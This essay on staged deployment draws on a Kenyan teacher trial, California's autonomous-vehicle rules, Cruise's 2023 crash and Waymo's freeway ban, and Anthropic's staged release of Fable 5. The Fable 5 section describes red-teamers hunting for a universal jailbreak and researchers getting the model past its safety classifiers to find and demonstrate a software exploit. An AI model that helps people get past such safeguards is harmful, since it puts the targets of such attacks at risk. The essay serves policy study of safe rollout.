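In Kenya, an effect present in one setting disappeared in another. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied extra teachers on fixed-term contracts, who cost less than civil servants and could in principle lose their jobs if they taught badly. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. Schools in the first group received no extra teacher. The charity World Vision managed the new teachers in the second group, and the Ministry of Education managed them in the third. The charity and the ministry offered identical contracts.

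Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the schools where World Vision managed the programme, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero where the ministry managed it. Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap.

The size of the planned expansion seems to have been part of the cause. The plan for 18,000 contract teachers across the country provoked the national teachers' union to demand permanent jobs and union wages for them. That dispute appears to have made teachers under the ministry doubt that their jobs depended on how well they taught. A programme with a few dozen teachers would probably not have provoked the union. The ministry also made fewer monitoring visits and paid teachers later, though only late pay was clearly linked to weaker results. Bold and colleagues are less certain of these explanations than of their finding that the effect vanished.

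The pilot ran from June 2010 to October 2011, but under political pressure the ministry hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, without waiting for the results. The national programme left out features that had produced larger gains in the pilot. It also offered teachers non-renewable two-year contracts, which removed one of the main reasons to expect them to work harder.

A trial of an AI system also tests the people who run it. If an AI company's own engineers set up an email agent at every pilot site and phone each week, a good result shows only that the agent works with their support. Customers who receive only a manual and a help desk may benefit much less.

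Buyers need the same caution. If a trial finds that pupils learn more maths when teachers lead their use of an AI tutor, an education ministry might buy the tutor for every school but leave pupils to use it alone. Some pupils might rarely open it, and others might let it do thinking they need to practise. It would be safer to repeat the trial first with the teachers, timetable and support that ordinary schools will have.

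### How California lets driverless cars expand

California requires driverless car companies to expand in steps. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it may apply to carry the public commercially. Ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000, and the company must prepare a safety case.

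These distances are far too short to prove that a car is safe, as RAND's calculation about road deaths showed, but requiring them can still keep out a system that fails often. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles for a permit.

The rules that apply after launch matter more. Companies need a modified permit before they make certain changes, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), and the DMV can revoke a permit if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". It can also limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. A regulator that can only choose between a full permit and none may hesitate to act on a moderate problem.

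### Cruise's crash and suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already carrying passengers in San Francisco when one of its cars badly injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. A human driver had hit the woman first and put her in the path of the Cruise car, according to Luu's condensed version of a report to the company's board. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive.

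Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most crashes, but it was disastrous in this one. A human driver would probably have got out to look before moving. The fault came to light when another vehicle threw a person under the car, which happens so rarely that a small trial would almost certainly have missed it.

The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. It received the complete video on 13 October, according to the suspension order, which is included in a filing published by the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2023). The department accused Cruise of withholding the footage of the dragging. On 24 October it suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise was also operating in Phoenix and Austin at the time and preparing to expand to more American cities and Japan,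 Bloomberg reported.

Cruise kept its permits for 22 days after the crash, and for half of that time the regulator lacked the most important evidence. A permit to expand should require the company to send the complete, unedited record of any serious incident within a day, so that the regulator doesn't have to depend on the company's choice of what to show.

### Waymo's growth and the freeway ban

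Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, moved more slowly. It began testing with safety drivers in California in 2014 and received its driverless testing permit in October 2018, according to the California DMV. A Waymo spokesperson said in Paoletto's (2026) *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company's cars had driven on the state's freeways for years before it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas and used freeways in five, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

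In spring 2026, Waymo's cars began driving into closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs that closed a ramp. In some Bay Area cases, the software prioritised avoiding other hazards and steered into the closed lanes. Waymo halted freeway trips in Phoenix, then in its other freeway markets. SFist (2026) reported that the wider halt came a day after Waymo had suspended all service in four other cities because of extreme weather and cars that drove into floods.

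In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that ran the same generation of its driving system, according to Self Driving Cars 360. One human driver's failure to notice a closure sign has no bearing on whether the next driver notices it. When thousands of cars share their software, one correction can fix all of them, but if it is inadequate, they all remain dangerous.

Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults.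 Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its overall record is strong, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own analysis. But an average over all roads can hide a fault that appears only beside a closed freeway lane, where people work on foot. The DMV had the better argument, because the same kind of mistake had returned after Waymo tried to fix it.

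Ordinary driving is a slow way to check such a fix. If the old software entered a closed zone once in every 1,000 encounters, it would still get through 500 encounters without a mistake 61% of the time (0.999^500), so a month without mistakes might not show that the fix worked. Waymo could learn faster by staging hundreds of different closures on a test track, then driving past real ones with a specialist at the wheel, as it is still allowed to do.

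The ban was also much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, so most passengers could still travel and the company kept gathering evidence there. Waymo had added freeways later as a separate part of the service, so it could remove them without closing the rest.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic widened access to its most capable models within weeks. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase among the first partners.

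On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join Project Glasswing once they had met the company's security requirements. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

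A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and told customers that its safeguards were now robust enough to do so. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept for selected partners. In the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks that span many requests.

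Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden help, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The testing was serious, and Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months. But the statements of 2 and 9 June are hard to reconcile, and a published release criterion would have let outsiders see what had changed between them.

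The restricted phase had mainly tested the model with vetted defenders, who didn't want to misuse it. This gave good evidence of the model's usefulness, but not of how well the classifiers would stop misuse by unvetted users. The decision to release it publicly therefore depended almost entirely on attacks by paid testers and on laboratory tests, although some customers tried Fable 5 early.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling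 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

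If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension prevented little harm, since attackers could have used other models. But officials who hear of a bypass three days after a worldwide release cannot immediately tell whether it is minor. If Anthropic had first released the classifiers to a few thousand ordinary users, the same discovery would have been less urgent, and the company could have corrected the classifiers before millions of people began to depend on the model.

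The episode also shows that a company can withdraw part of a service only if it has prepared to do so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such checks would have let American customers keep their access, but would have required collecting more personal data from everyone. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

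Anthropic handled biology more gradually, admitting many users first and adding capabilities later. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it narrowed the block, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask about their lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By September, Fable 5.1 was on general sale, but its less restricted counterpart was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

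### Expanding in fixed multiples

A company can limit the damage from an unseen fault by multiplying its users by the same modest number at each step. Suppose a stage of n sessions passes without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many sessions, the expected number of incidents at that rate is

(3/n) × kn = 3k.

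The limit on expected incidents depends only on how many times larger the deployment becomes, because the number of sessions cancels out. After a clean month with 200 employees, expanding to 1,000 users would lead to at most about 15 expected incidents in the next month. Going straight to two million users could lead to 30,000. A company that could fix about 15 serious incidents in a month should therefore expand to no more than five times as many users.

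The formula works only if the next stage resembles the last, so the company should change one important thing at a time. It also does not help with harms too serious to accept even once. For those, the company has to rely on limiting what the agent can do and on having skilled people try to make it fail.

If each step multiplies the number of users by five, the agent would need six steps to get from 200 users to two million. At a month per step, that would take half a year. The plan might begin like this.

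| Users | What changes | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The company's own staff use the agent, and a person approves each message | Faster replies than in the comparison group, and fewer incidents than the stopping rule allows |
| 1,000 | Staff at several outside firms join, with help from the company's engineers | The firms' own records match the company's count of incidents |
| 5,000 | The company picks firms by lot and gives them only the ordinary help desk | Users still catch most planted errors, and the agent still saves enough time to be worth its risks |
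| 5,000 | The agent may send routine messages by itself | Hired attackers cannot make it send confidential files, and the company can withdraw the new power within minutes |
| 25,000 | Anyone may sign up until the places run out | Attacks and misuse stay within the limits set beforehand, and the help desk keeps up |

The company keeps the trial at 5,000 users when it gives the agent the ability to send messages, so that it does not add users and abilities at the same time. When results are unclear, the company should keep the trial at the same size for another month instead of expanding it because no problems have been reported.

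Support is the easiest condition to leave better than it will be in general use. The company can measure how much support matters by copying the Kenyan design and randomly assigning half of the new firms to get help from its engineers and the other half to get only the help desk. If the agent works well only with the engineers' help, the company must either pay for engineers at every site or sell the agent to fewer customers.

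A comparison group becomes harder to keep as the product spreads, because customers without it complain. At each new step, the company could give access to 95% of eligible customers and make the other 5%, chosen by lottery, wait a month. Comparing the two groups would show whether the time saved had fallen from, say, 10% to 3%. A risk worth taking for the larger benefit may not be worth taking for the smaller one, even if the agent is no more dangerous than before.

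The ability to scale back a deployment needs the same care. The company should be able to withdraw the agent from one function, one kind of customer or one region, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving, and should practise doing so each time the deployment grows. Its contracts should warn customers that access may shrink. Otherwise, a firm that has reorganised its office around the agent can reasonably demand to keep it.

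### Weighing the cost of delay

Careful expansion also harms people if the system would have helped them. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers cause about 77 injuries per 100 million miles. If Waymo's 82% reduction applied to those injuries and to new roads, about 63 of them would be avoidable. A regulator will still find it easier to justify a delay than a crash, because nobody can identify the people injured as a result of a delay, while the case of the woman under the Cruise car was widely publicized.

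The right length for a trial depends on how likely the system is to do harm. Suppose an AI system that warns hospitals of sepsis would save ten lives a month across a country if it works, but cause 15 extra deaths a month if it misleads doctors. Without a comparison group, hospitals would need six months to notice the harm, since some sepsis patients die anyway. A randomised trial in a tenth of hospitals would reveal it in two months. The table gives the expected number of lives saved over the first six months.

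| | 5% chance that it does harm | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere at once | 53 | 30 | 0 |
| Two-month trial, then release if it works | 40 | 33 | 24 |
| Four-month trial, then release if it works | 23 | 18 | 12 |

If earlier evidence makes harm very unlikely, even the two-month trial leads to a net loss of life, but at a 20% chance of harm it saves a few lives. The four-month trial is worse than the two-month one in every column because, by assumption, the extra two months reveal nothing new. Regulators should therefore ask what each extra month would reveal, and developers should have to give evidence that the chance of harm is low before they rely on the first column.

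A developer can often shorten the wait for some users by releasing the safer part of a product first. Anthropic estimated that holding back Fable 5 until its biology safeguards were more precise would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it with biology use blocked let programmers and office workers start in June, though biologists had to keep waiting.

Delaying general release can also become less useful over time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Keeping the model from the public gave defenders a head start only until then, and it helped only if they used the time to repair their software. Anthropic said that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so more money for repairs might have protected people better than a longer restriction.

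The people who bear the risk are not always those who gain from a faster expansion. A patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept an uncertain one, but the construction workers on Route 101 gained nothing from someone else's quicker ride to the airport. A stranger whose medical letter the email agent sent to the wrong address would gain nothing either. A company should not treat its users' convenience as offsetting the risk to such people. It should slow the expansion until it has reduced that risk, even if its customers would rather not wait.
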